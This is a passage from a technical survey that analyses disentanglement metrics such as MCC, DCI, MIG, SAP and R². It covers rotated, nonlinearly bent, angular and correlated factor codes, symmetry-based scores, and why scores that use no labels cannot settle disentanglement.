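The second copies in the duplicated code don't affect MCC because it matches each factor to only one unit. A third unit that mixed f1 and f2 wouldn't affect it either, so MCC doesn't measure the compactness or modularity of the whole code. For the dropped code, the value depends on whether the average includes unmatched factors. Joshi and colleagues average over the matched pairs only, and in their test with ten factors, MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the code kept one of them.

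### A rotation by 22.5 degrees

The rotated code in the table turns the factors by 45 degrees, which is the extreme case. A smaller angle shows better how the scores differ. Take two independent factors with a variance of 1, and the code

u1 = cos θ · f1 + sin θ · f2, u2 = −sin θ · f1 + cos θ · f2.

At θ = 22.5°, f1 accounts for cos² θ = 0.854 of the first unit's variance and f2 for the remaining 0.146. The shares are reversed for the second unit.

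| Score | 0° | 10° | 22.5° | 40° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R², linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SAP with R² | 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement, importance = R² | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement, importance = absolute weight | 1 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |

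The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores stay at 100% at every angle below 45°, because one unit still varies less than the other. That order is reliable even at 44° because, with one factor fixed, both units follow the same remaining factor, so chance variation in a batch affects them equally.

SAP falls smoothly, since the gap cos² θ − sin² θ equals cos 2θ. DCI disentanglement falls much faster, and its value depends on how importance is measured, which papers rarely report. If importance is R², f1 accounts for 85% of the first unit's importance, and the code scores 0.40. If importance is the absolute weight of a linear probe, the weights are 0.92 and 0.38, so f1's share is only 71% and the same code scores 0.13.

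MCC is the most lenient of the scores that respond to the angle. It can be 0.92 when both units mix the two factors, so a value that high doesn't imply near-perfect recovery. Its lowest value depends on the number of factors, and is 0.71 for two factors mixed evenly over two units but 0.5 for four factors over four units. Beyond 45° all the scores rise again, and at 90° the two units have swapped factors.

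Joshi and colleagues tested codes that mix ten factors with a random matrix, and varied the matrix's condition number κ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch. DCI disentanglement was close to zero for every κ above 1. They call this a false negative because a mixed code that keeps all the information about the factors scores about as low as a useless one. But a low score is correct if a disentangled code must match the factors up to permutation and rescaling, and DCI's separate informativeness score distinguishes the two cases.

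The paper's use of κ as a measure of mixing is also doubtful. The paper states that κ = 1 reduces to one-to-one recovery, but by its own formula κ = 1 allows any rotation. The 22.5-degree code, which mixes both factors, has κ = 1. κ also rises when a factor is only rescaled, so the code (f1, f2/50) has κ = 50 even though it mixes nothing.

### Curves

Bending changes the scores differently than rotation does. Researchers compute MCC with either Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, or Spearman's, which does the same after replacing all values with their ranks. Any curve that only rises keeps the ranks, so Spearman's version of MCC tests the second standard. The next table assumes independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution.

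| Code | MCC, Pearson | MCC, Spearman | R², linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh of each factor | 0.96 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Cube of each factor | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rotated by 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the Pearson column would prefer the rotated code to the cubed one. The other two columns together show how a code changed the factors. A Spearman MCC of 1 with a lower R² indicates that the code bends each factor, and an R² of 1 with a lower Spearman MCC indicates that it mixes them linearly.

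The Pearson values also depend on how the factors are distributed. If the factors are uniform between −1 and 1, the cubes score 0.92, almost the same as the rotation. The 15th-power code in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, which has a SAP of 0.32, would get a Pearson MCC of 0.57 and a Spearman MCC of 1.

Applying an increasing function to a unit changes the thresholds at which decision trees split it but not the feature importances, so DCI disentanglement is 1 for both bent codes. It is also 1 with a lasso, because the cube of f1 is still uncorrelated with f2. The lasso's informativeness does fall, however.

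Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of bending the factors with codes they wrote from formulas, mostly using five factors, 1,000 examples and five random seeds. As they gradually replaced each factor with a curved version of itself, Spearman's MCC and DCI disentanglement stayed nearly constant, but scores based on mutual information did badly. In theory an invertible curve leaves mutual information unchanged, so the poor scores must come from errors in estimating it, as they did when Carbonneau and colleagues used bins of equal width.

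R² was the least stable score on bent codes. With 50 examples, its standard deviation across seeds was about 0.35, and it needed roughly 500 examples to settle, whereas MCC was usually stable by 100. R² also depends on the type of probe. Joshi and colleagues define it with a linear probe but describe a nonlinear one in their analysis of uninformative codes. A flexible enough nonlinear probe would recover the factors after cubing, rotation or any other invertible change, so R² would test a weaker standard than any of the three.

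Spearman's correlation is also limited, because it requires the code to preserve the order of the values. For the one-to-one code with relabelled values, both versions of MCC are 0, although each unit still determines its factor.

### Angles

None of the three standards covers an angle that a model stores as a sine in one unit and a cosine in another. The two units determine the angle only when combined.

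Suppose two units encode an angle as its sine and cosine. If the angle is spread evenly from 0° to 360°, its absolute Pearson correlation is 0.78 with the sine and 0 with the cosine, so MCC is at most 0.78. Using rank correlation lowers this limit to 0.75. A linear probe on both units explains 61% of the variance, no more than the sine alone. Trees can combine splits on both units, and DCI disentanglement should be 1 because both units encode the same factor.

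Joshi and colleagues found roughly this pattern. MCC was about 0.85 with two units per factor and about 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. For more than two units per factor, however, they divided the factor's range into intervals and let one unit respond to each, so the ten-unit result is not about angles. The drop in MCC at two units also depends on how much of the circle the factor covers, because the sine only rises over a half turn centred on zero.

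An obvious fix is to record the angle's sine and cosine as two factors, so that a linear probe reaches an R² of 1. But MCC is still only 0.71 if the model measures the angle from a line 45° away, because both units are then mixtures of the recorded sine and cosine. The starting line of an angle is arbitrary, so this rotation doesn't affect the quality of the code. A score can avoid the penalty by treating the two units as one plane.

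### Scores based on symmetry

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of factor values. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. An object that leaves the grid on one side re-enters on the other, and the colours form a circle, so horizontal position, vertical position and colour all behave like angles. A code is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each affected by only one kind of transformation. A subspace may have several dimensions and any basis. The code is linearly disentangled if each transformation also acts on its subspace as a matrix.

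For an object on a grid with N steps in each direction, a code can use six units, a cosine and a sine for each of three properties. Moving the object one step to the right rotates the pair for horizontal position by 360°/N and leaves the other four units unchanged. This code meets the linear definition of disentanglement exactly, but it isn't compact because it uses two units for each property.

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear definition into a measure. The central condition is

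h(g·x) = ρ(g)·h(x),

where x is an image, h(x) its code, g a transformation and ρ(g) the matrix that stands for g. Transforming the image and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying the matrix. For factors that behave like angles, the procedure is as follows.

1. For one factor, subtract from each code the average code over all values of that factor, with the other factors held fixed. This removes whatever does not depend on the factor.
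2. Use principal component analysis to find the plane in which the remaining codes vary most, and project them onto it.
3. Turn each point back by its known angle, multiplied by a whole number ω.
4. Compute the average squared distance of the turned points from their mean, and keep the lowest value over ω from −10 to 10.
5. Average over the factors. Zero is best.

For a sine and cosine pair, step 3 moves every point to the same place, so the measure is 0. Choosing a different starting line changes where the points land, but the measure is still 0. It also stays 0 if a rotation mixes all the units of the code, because step 2 finds the plane wherever it lies.

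The practical version is stricter than the definition, and Tonnaer and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the exact measure. Suppose the cosine has twice the amplitude of the sine, so the points form an ellipse. A suitable matrix still moves the code correctly, so the exact measure is 0. But step 3 is limited to rotations, and the turned points lie on a circle of radius 0.5, so the practical version gives 0.25.

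Tonnaer and colleagues trained ten models per method on images of a white square that moves horizontally and vertically and re-enters at the opposite edge. Their own method, LSBD-VAE, also receives pairs of images labelled with the movement between them.

| Score on the square images | beta-VAE | LSBD-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry measure (lower is better) | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| beta-VAE score | 0.98 | 1.00 |
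| FactorVAE score | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Modularity score | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| MIG | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| SAP | 0.02 | 0.02 |

LSBD-VAE's value of 0.00 is unsurprising because its training objective includes a version of the measure. The last two rows are more informative because MIG and SAP are almost the same for a code that meets the symmetry definition and one that doesn't. Tonnaer and colleagues explain that both scores measure whether a single unit captures each factor, but a position that wraps around, like an angle, needs at least two units.

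DCI disentanglement should not have this problem, but it scored 0.38, far below the values near 1 that Joshi and colleagues found for sine and cosine codes. With two factors, a score of about 0.38 results if 15% of every unit's importance is for the wrong factor. Tonnaer and colleagues blame their boosted trees, which they say predict circular factors badly and therefore use too many units. The trees were also classifiers, which treat the 64 positions as unrelated labels, while Joshi and colleagues used continuous factors. The estimator probably accounts for most of the difference in scores.

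Tonnaer and colleagues conclude that codes with good symmetry scores also do well on many of the older metrics. Their results for COIL-100, photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, only partly support this. LSBD-VAE did much better than the beta-VAE on the symmetry measure, where lower is better (0.11 against 0.58), but worse on the FactorVAE metric (0.66 against 0.74) and Modularity (0.80 against 0.98).

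The measure needs known transformations, and its practical version needs images for every combination of them. Tonnaer and colleagues did not apply it to the usual disentanglement data sets because those lack a clear symmetry structure. In dSprites, for example, no natural transformation turns a heart into an ellipse.

Painter and colleagues had earlier proposed an Independence Score, which tests whether different transformations affect independent parts of the code. One simple test of independence is whether changes in different factors move the code in perpendicular directions. In the 22.5-degree code, f1 moves the code along (0.92, −0.38) and f2 along (0.38, 0.92). These directions are perpendicular, as they would be for any other angle. In the code (f1, f1 + f2), the directions are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. Rotating the code therefore doesn't change the result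 of this kind of test, but other invertible linear maps can, while R² is 1 for both codes.

### Whether a rotated code is worse

Under the symmetry definition, a rotated code is as good as an aligned one. Higgins and colleagues say that the subspaces for horizontal and vertical position need not follow the Cartesian axes, and that "any rotation of the axes is also acceptable". They also say their definition still requires modularity. This is true of subspaces, but a single unit of a rotated code can still depend on two factors.

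Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on how one divides up the transformations. A code that mixes horizontal and vertical position inseparably is entangled if they count as separate factors, but disentangled if position counts as one factor and colour stays separate. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* uses the simpler example of rectangles, which one can describe by length and width or by diagonal and width. A unit that follows the diagonal is a mixture only if the chosen factors are length and width.

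Some sets of factors cannot be separated. Turning an object by 90° around one axis and then around another gives a different result from the reverse order. Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations in three dimensions do not split into three independent parts. If a data set records rotation as three angles anyway, every model would lose points for failing to separate them.

The case for alignment depends on how people use single units. In the 22.5-degree code, raising the first unit by 1 raises f1 by 0.92 and f2 by 0.38, so anyone who uses that unit to change an object's size will also move the object. Rotation also hurts predictors that use one unit at a time. Eastwood and colleagues found that random forests needed more capacity than linear probes to read a linear mixture. The rotation does not hurt a linear probe on the whole code.

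Video also provides evidence that some axes are not arbitrary. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between video frames. Most changes were small and a few were large. If the factors change independently in this way, a large change usually affects only one of them. An aligned code then changes mainly in one unit, while a rotated code changes in several. The paper proves that this pattern is enough to recover the factors up to their order and signs, which is stricter than the first standard.

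The proof requires changes whose distribution is sparser than a normal one, because independent normal changes of equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation. It also assumes that the factors are independent, and the paper notes that in real video they are not, since an object's motion typically changes its position and apparent size together. The videos therefore give a reason to prefer aligned axes for factors that mostly change one at a time, but not for the sine and cosine of one angle, which nearly always change together.

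## Factors that are correlated or redundant

Most of the calculations so far assume that the factors are independent, as they are in dSprites and the other standard data sets, but factors in the world rarely are. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of foot length and body height, which rise together across a population although each can differ while the other stays the same. This correlation changes a code's scores even if the code stays the same, and some scores are then higher for a mixed code than for a clean one.

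### A perfect code with an imperfect table

Suppose f1 and f2 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so their correlation is ρ. In the one-to-one code, the first unit equals f1 and the second equals f2.

If ρ = 0, the table of mutual information has 1 bit in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. For any other ρ, the second unit also carries information about f1, because f2 does. The off-diagonal entries equal the mutual information between the factors themselves,

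I(f1; f2) = 1 − h((1 + ρ)/2),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. MIG subtracts this entry from the diagonal one and divides by the factor's entropy, which is 1 bit. The result for the one-to-one code is

MIG = h((1 + ρ)/2).

When there are more factors, each factor's term is the fraction of its entropy that remains once the most closely related other factor is known. This fraction depends only on the data.

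The rotated code has the units (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2. The sum determines both factors when they agree and is 0 otherwise, while the difference determines both when they disagree and is 0 otherwise. The sum therefore carries (1 + ρ)/2 bits of information about each factor and the difference carries (1 − ρ)/2, so the gap is ρ. The squared correlations have the same values, so SAP is also ρ.

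| Score | One-to-one, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | Rotated, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| SAP with R² | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Modularity score | 1 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement, linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| R² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIG ranks the rotated code above the one-to-one code when ρ exceeds about 0.66, and SAP does when ρ exceeds 0.62. DCI avoids this reversal because its probe takes the whole code as input. The first unit gives f1 exactly, so the second adds nothing to the prediction.

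DCI's advantage depends on noise-free units. If each unit is its factor plus independent noise, the probe for f1 also uses the correlated unit for f2 to reduce the noise in its estimate. If importance is the absolute weight and ρ = 0.8, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers disentanglement from 1 to 0.85, and a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers it to 0.19. Each unit still encodes only one factor, and both codes would score 1 if the factors were uncorrelated.

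Joshi and colleagues measured how correlation between factors affects MIG, using one-to-one codes of five or more normally distributed factors. MIG fell from about 0.8 without correlation to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. MIG without correlation should have been 1, so some of the shortfall is estimation error. The result at 0.99 is close to the derived value. A normal factor sorted into 20 bins has about 3.7 bits of entropy, and a second factor at that correlation shares up to 2.8 of them.

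Dependence in the data can also be used to excuse low scores. In *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder that learns causal relations between its units. Its MIG was 0.17 on images of a pendulum and its shadow, and 0.015 on images of water flowing from a container. They say low values are expected because MIG rewards independence. But the supervised version of CausalVAE, a rival model that also represents dependent factors, scored 0.59 and 0.77 on the same images, so much higher values were possible despite the dependence.

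### Correlated pairs in trained models

Träuble and colleagues made five training data sets, each with one correlated pair of factors, and tested what variational autoencoders learn from them.

- Shapes3D, with object size correlated with viewing angle, object colour with object size, or object colour with viewing angle.
- dSprites, with orientation correlated with horizontal position.
- MPI3D, with the robotic arm's two degrees of freedom correlated.

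If both factors of a pair run from 0 to 1, the values c₁ and c₂ appear together with a probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²)).

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For factors with many values, σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. All other factors remained uniform. Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models in this part of their study, 180 for each combination of data set and correlation strength, using the six methods from the study by Locatello and colleagues.

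Träuble and colleagues prove that if the factors are dependent and the units are independent, a model can match the data's distribution exactly only with an entangled code. A variational autoencoder's fixed distribution p(z) treats the units as independent. If one unit encoded size and another encoded angle, sampling from p(z) would produce every combination of the two, including those that rarely occur in the data.

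Shapes3D models trained on data with a strong correlation between size and angle typically had two units that each encoded both factors. One unit encoded position along the line of correlation, where size and angle increase together, and the other encoded position across it. This is close to the rotated code. The sum and difference of two factors with equal variance are uncorrelated however strongly the factors correlate, so they suit a model trained to make its units independent.

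The usual scores did not show this change. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the beta-VAE score, FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP or DCI disentanglement as the correlation grew stronger, whether they used correlated or uncorrelated data to compute the scores. They attribute this partly to averaging over all the factors. With the six factors in Shapes3D, a code that is perfect except for one evenly mixed pair would still have a DCI disentanglement of 0.87. Differences between seeds can easily hide a drop of that size.

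On the two correlated factors alone, DCI disentanglement fell as the correlation ρ grew, but the other scores showed weak trends or none. For MIG and SAP, the formulas point to what may be one reason. If the evaluation data are also correlated, both scores rise with ρ for a rotated code, so a stronger correlation partly hides the mixing it causes.

Träuble and colleagues therefore scored each pair of factors separately, using the network of links that Locatello and colleagues had built from tree importances. A pair's score is the highest threshold at which a shared unit still connects the two factors after all weaker links are removed. A higher score means the factors are harder to separate.

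| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D but small on the other two data sets. On MPI3D, the pair scored 0.49 on a version of the score based on mutual information even without correlation, compared with a median of 0.25 for the other pairs. The two factors were thus already entangled, and the strongest correlation raised the value only to 0.54.

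Two further experiments support the view that the models had rotated the factors rather than lost them. Replacing the two mixed units with a linear regression fitted to labels for just 100 images lowered the pair's value on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17. Träuble and colleagues also trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, which gives the model some information about how to separate the factors. These models often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score at every strength of correlation. Their training data were still correlated, so correlation itself does not prevent a high score.

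### When correlation raises MCC

MCC has the opposite problem to MIG. It stays at 1 for a one-to-one code at any correlation, but it can also approach 1 for a mixed one. Joshi and colleagues prove this with a code in which each unit adds a fraction ε of the other factor,

u1 = f1 + ε·f2, u2 = ε·f1 + f2,

where ε lies between 0 and 1 and both factors have a variance of 1. The covariance of f1 and u1 is 1 + ερ, and the variance of u1 is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the correlation

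r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

By symmetry, f2 and u2 have the same correlation, so MCC equals r. As ρ approaches 1, the numerator and denominator both approach 1 + ε, so r approaches 1. The two factors are then almost the same variable, and any weighted sum of them is almost a multiple of either. As ρ approaches −1, both approach 1 − ε and r again approaches 1. The lowest value of r is √(1 − ε²), at ρ = −ε. With ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.94 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.9.

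Joshi and colleagues state the result for every linearly mixed code, but it has exceptions. The rotated code's second unit is proportional to f1 − f2, and its correlation with either factor is √((1 − ρ)/2) in absolute value. This approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1, so the MCC of the rotated code falls towards 0.5. The same happens whenever a unit's weights cancel, because the unit then encodes only the difference between the factors. Joshi and colleagues used random mixing matrices, whose weights almost never cancel exactly. Trained models might come close, since the Shapes3D models of Träuble and colleagues had one unit that moved across the line of correlation.

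In the experiments with random matrices, MCC for the mixed codes reached 0.97, and the problem became worse with more factors. DCI disentanglement separated the clean and mixed codes more, but with ten factors it stayed near zero for every mixed code, which Joshi and colleagues call a false negative.

They require a score to depend only on the encoder and to stay the same when the correlation between factors changes. R² meets this requirement, and they recommend it for correlated factors. But R² does not account for linear mixing, so it does not show whether single units correspond to single factors.

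### Counting the factors that can vary freely

Correlated factors still have some freedom of their own. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider factors that others determine completely, and illustrate this with an electrical circuit. Sensors record four quantities: the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two physical laws connect them,

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = I·R,

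where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a property of the material. Anyone who knows T and I can calculate R and V. The list has four factors, but the *effective number of factors* is 4 − 2 = 2, the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints.

A code that holds only T and I loses no information, even though it omits two of the four factors. A code that holds only T and R also omits two, but it loses the current. Joshi and colleagues want a metric to give the first code a score of 1 and the second a score below 1. They distinguish resistance, which depends on one other factor, from voltage, which depends on two.

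To test this, they built codes that kept some of ten factors perfectly and dropped the rest. In the first version, all the factors were independent. In the second, one factor was the cube of another. In the third, one factor was a function of two others.

| Score | Independent factors | One factor fixed by another | One factor fixed by two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 1 however many are dropped | 1 however many are dropped | 1 however many are dropped |
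| R² | falls with each factor dropped | near 1 after the redundant factor is dropped | falls as if all were independent |
| DCI disentanglement | falls as factors are dropped | near 1 after the redundant factor is dropped | falls as if all were independent |
| MIG and InfoMEC | falls | falls | falls |

The DCI row follows the paper's third figure, which conflicts with the caption of the first. In that caption, as in the proof described earlier, the DCI disentanglement score is perfect even after nine of ten factors are lost. The two results fit different conventions for assigning importances to a factor that no unit encodes.

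The convention also determines whether DCI can detect redundancy. Suppose the code drops the cubed factor, so that the unit for the original factor encodes both. If the importances for each factor sum to 1, disentanglement is 0.94, compared with the 0.86 calculated earlier for a dropped independent factor. If a dropped independent factor instead has zero importance, as the proof assumes, dropping it leaves disentanglement at 1. Dropping the redundant factor still gives about 0.94, so a code that loses no information scores lower than one that does.

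Redundancy can lower DCI disentanglement even for a complete one-to-one code. If f2 is the cube of f1, a decision tree can predict either factor equally well from either unit. If the tree divides the importance evenly between the two units, the score is 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with twenty. This fits the dip that Joshi and colleagues observed, which shrank with more factors. A linear probe avoids the dip because it can predict each factor exactly from its own unit and gains nothing from the other. Joshi and colleagues instead explain this by saying that a normal variable and its cube are uncorrelated, but their correlation is 0.77.

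The paper calls the failure to detect redundancy among several factors a fundamental limitation of all the metrics. That seems too strong for R² and DCI, which both use a probe on the whole code. A probe that can multiply two units would recover voltage from current and resistance. The paper also describes DCI's probe inconsistently, as nonlinear in one place and as a lasso in another. A lasso would miss the product of two independent factors centred on zero, because it is uncorrelated with both. But currents and resistances in a real circuit are usually not centred on zero. If each varies independently by about 10% around its mean, a linear probe on the two explains 99.5% of the variance in voltage.

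A little noise can also change the effective number of factors. Ong and colleagues' pendulum images have four factors, and two of them, the pendulum's angle and the light's position, determine the other two, the shadow's length and position. But they added noise to the shadow's length and position, with a standard deviation one tenth of each quantity's own. Strictly, this raises the effective number from two to four, although the shadow's factors can still vary very little independently of the other two. If a score had to be below 1 for any code that leaves out the shadow's factors, it would count a small loss of information as a failure.

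### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is a score that expects the factors to depend on each other. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, use fruit as their example. A unit that encodes the shape of a banana also makes yellow likely, and no encoder could prevent this. They therefore ask whether the unit has any information about colour *once the shape is known*. For a unit u and a factor f, they define

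minimality = I(u; f) / H(u) and sufficiency = I(u; f) / H(f),

after sorting continuous units into bins. Minimality is the share of the unit's information that concerns the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the unit holds. The code's minimality averages the best value for each unit, and its sufficiency averages the best value for each factor. A one-to-one code gets 1 on both at any correlation.

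Sufficiency is the simpler score that Chen and colleagues rejected in favour of MIG. It omits MIG's subtraction, so it penalises neither correlation nor duplication. For the rotated code with two yes-or-no factors, sufficiency is (1 + ρ)/2, which rises from 0.5 when the factors are independent to 0.9 when their correlation ρ is 0.8. Minimality rises from 0.33 to 0.42 over the same range. Like JEMMIG, minimality penalises any extra detail in a unit.

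Almudévar and Ortega want the scores of a mixed code to rise in this way, because a unit that mixes shape and colour still mostly encodes shape if the two nearly coincide. In their test with four constructed factors, DCI disentanglement hardly changed with the dependence between factors, which they count against the metric. Joshi and colleagues would count the same result in its favour. At the strongest dependence, all four factors are the same variable, so no score could distinguish a unit that encodes one of them from a unit that encodes another.

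In Almudévar and Ortega's tests on 36 trained encoders per data set, sufficiency had the most stable correlation with how accurately a classifier predicted factors under different patterns of dependence. This result is less persuasive than it looks because the classifier had to predict each factor from a single unit, and sufficiency measures how much information a single unit contains about a factor. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge that their scores need labels, and that binning becomes impractical for factors or units with many dimensions.

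T-MEX, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025, statistically tests whether a unit still carries information about one factor when another is known. When f1 and f2 are correlated, the unit for f2 in a one-to-one code is also correlated with f1, but this relation disappears among examples with the same f2, whereas in a mixed code it remains. Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX stayed near 1 for one-to-one codes of five or more factors at every correlation they tested. T-MEX returned no value for codes of two factors or for samples of 50 examples, and it needed about 500 examples to be reliable.

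T-MEX did not pass the test for redundant factors, and exact redundancy is a problem for any conditional test. If f2 is the cube of f1, holding f1 fixed also fixes f2, so a conditional test cannot show which of the two factors a unit encodes.

A third option is to keep the old scores and compute them on data in which the factors are independent. In the example with two yes-or-no factors, this restores the correct order, with a MIG of 1 for the one-to-one code and 0 for the rotated code. This is easy with synthetic data, because every combination is available. Collected data must be thinned until all four combinations are equally common, which leaves a fraction 1 − ρ of the examples, or a fifth at a correlation of 0.8 and a hundredth at 0.99. The method is impossible for the circuit, because the voltage cannot change while the current and resistance stay fixed.

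Balanced data also contain combinations that were rare or absent in training, so the score depends partly on how the encoder handles unfamiliar images. This may matter less than it seems. Träuble and colleagues took a model trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data and encoded combinations of size and angle that had almost no chance of appearing in training. The new codes extended the existing grid in a regular way, and the decoder reconstructed the images. But even with balanced data, the overall scores did not show which pair of factors was mixed.

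### Whether using a correlation is a fault

These proposals differ on how a good code should handle a real correlation. A model that describes people with one unit for overall size, instead of separate units for height and foot length, loses little information. If height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance after scaling, their sum explains 90% of the variance in each. Träuble and colleagues concede that such a code would be desirable for someone who only wants to match the training data or generate more examples like them.

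They give three reasons to want separate units anyway. A code that separates the factors should keep working in a population where the correlation is different. It should also let a user change one factor alone, such as a person's foot size but not their height. The third reason is fairness, because a prediction should not depend on a protected attribute that happens to correlate with something relevant. In their models, a measure of unfairness between the two correlated factors rose as the correlation got stronger.

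All three reasons apply to correlations that can break. In a population where foot length and height are independent, the unit for overall size explains only 50% of the variance in each, so the code fails at a task it seemed to do well. Ohm's law will not break this way, so a code that keeps current and resistance loses nothing by having no unit for voltage. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation. Before a score penalizes a code for relying on a dependency, someone has to decide whether that dependency is permanent.

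Causal relations make this decision harder, because a dependence can be permanent in only one direction. Moving the light moves the pendulum's shadow, but painting a different shadow on the image would not move the light. Ong and colleagues leave the interventional robustness score out of their pendulum tests, arguing that it would penalise a model whose shadow unit correctly responds to the light. The score need not do so, because it is defined to hold the shadow fixed while the other factors change. This is difficult in practice because the pendulum data contain few images in which the light moves and the shadow does not.

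## Labels, and scoring without them

All the scores described so far need recorded factor values, which photographs, sound recordings and sensor readings usually lack. Scoring a model of such data requires either obtaining labels or finding a score that doesn't need them.

### What each score needs

Some scores need images with chosen factors held fixed, while others need only a labelled sample.

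| Score | What the user must have |
|---|---|
| beta-VAE score, FactorVAE score, interventional robustness | images with any chosen factor held fixed while others change |
| Symmetry measure | images for every combination of known transformations |
| MIG, Modularity score, MCC | a labelled sample |
| SAP, DCI, R² | a labelled sample to train the probes and another to test them |

Locatello and colleagues used 15,000 images to compute SAP. For dSprites, which has five factors, that means 75,000 labels, which would be a lot of work for a person labelling photographs.

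To see how many examples are enough, they computed every score twice on the same models and compared the two rankings. The rankings were stable with 10,000 examples but much less so with 100. The FactorVAE score and the interventional robustness score needed the fewest examples, followed by DCI disentanglement and MIG. For the FactorVAE score, this may partly reflect how examples are counted, because 100 examples with the usual batches of 64 would use 6,400 images.

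Binning makes noise units appear to carry information about a factor. This error is small with 10,000 images but serious in small samples. With 100 images and 20 bins, a unit of evenly spread noise appears to carry about 2.5 bits of information about a position coordinate in dSprites, compared with about 4.1 bits for a unit that copies the coordinate.

### Tuning an unsupervised method with labels

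Most methods in this literature are unsupervised, meaning they train on images alone. But researchers often choose the regularisation strength, and sometimes the best training run, by a score that needs labels. Locatello and colleagues object that someone who has these labels could also use them in training. Researchers should then compare the method with methods that train on labels.

They also argue that it isn't enough to fix a list of settings in advance and report that one of them, with one seed, reached a high score. This shows that a good model exists but doesn't help someone who has no labels find it. The best run can also score far above a typical one. If scores follow a bell curve across seeds, the best of 50 runs is on average more than two standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the settings on a labelled data set and reusing them elsewhere barely helps, as the transfer experiment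 showed.

The practice continues in recent work. Barami and colleagues, in their benchmark of sequence models, tried about 100 combinations of settings per method. For each data set, they kept the combination that did best on validation data, as judged with the help of classifiers trained on the true labels. The comparison is reasonable because it treats all the methods alike, but the results show how well an unsupervised method can perform when someone uses labels to choose its settings.

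Labels also determine which description of the data counts as correct. A model that encodes colour as hue and saturation loses points if the data set records red, green and blue. Shapes3D takes its colours from a circle of hues and records the hue, so a model that encodes hue has an advantage there. Labels can also leave out factors. Duan and colleagues point out that the cars in Cars3D differ in colour but have no colour label, so a model that gives car colour its own unit gets no credit for it.

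### Why the images cannot settle the matter

Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement needs further assumptions, and their proof also limits what a score without labels can do. The proof works because a mixture of independent factors can have exactly the same distribution as the factors themselves.

The simplest case is a model with two independent standard normal units and a decoder that turns them into images. If we rotate the two units by 45 degrees, the new units are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder can undo the rotation and then generate the image. The two models produce the same images with the same probabilities, although each unit of the second model depends on both units of the first.

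If two independent factors are instead uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the pair and convert the results back. A 45-degree rotation changes the values 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.82 and 0.82. The new variables are again independent and uniform over the whole data set. Locatello and colleagues prove that any independent factors with a density have infinitely many such mixtures, in which every new variable depends on every old one.

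For scoring, the argument runs as follows.

1. The same images can come from factors f or from factors g, where each g mixes all the f's.
2. A score without labels can use only the images and the model.
3. Suppose the model's units match f. If f generated the images, the model is disentangled. If g did, it is entangled.
4. The images and the model are the same in both cases, so the score is the same too, and it must be wrong in one of them.

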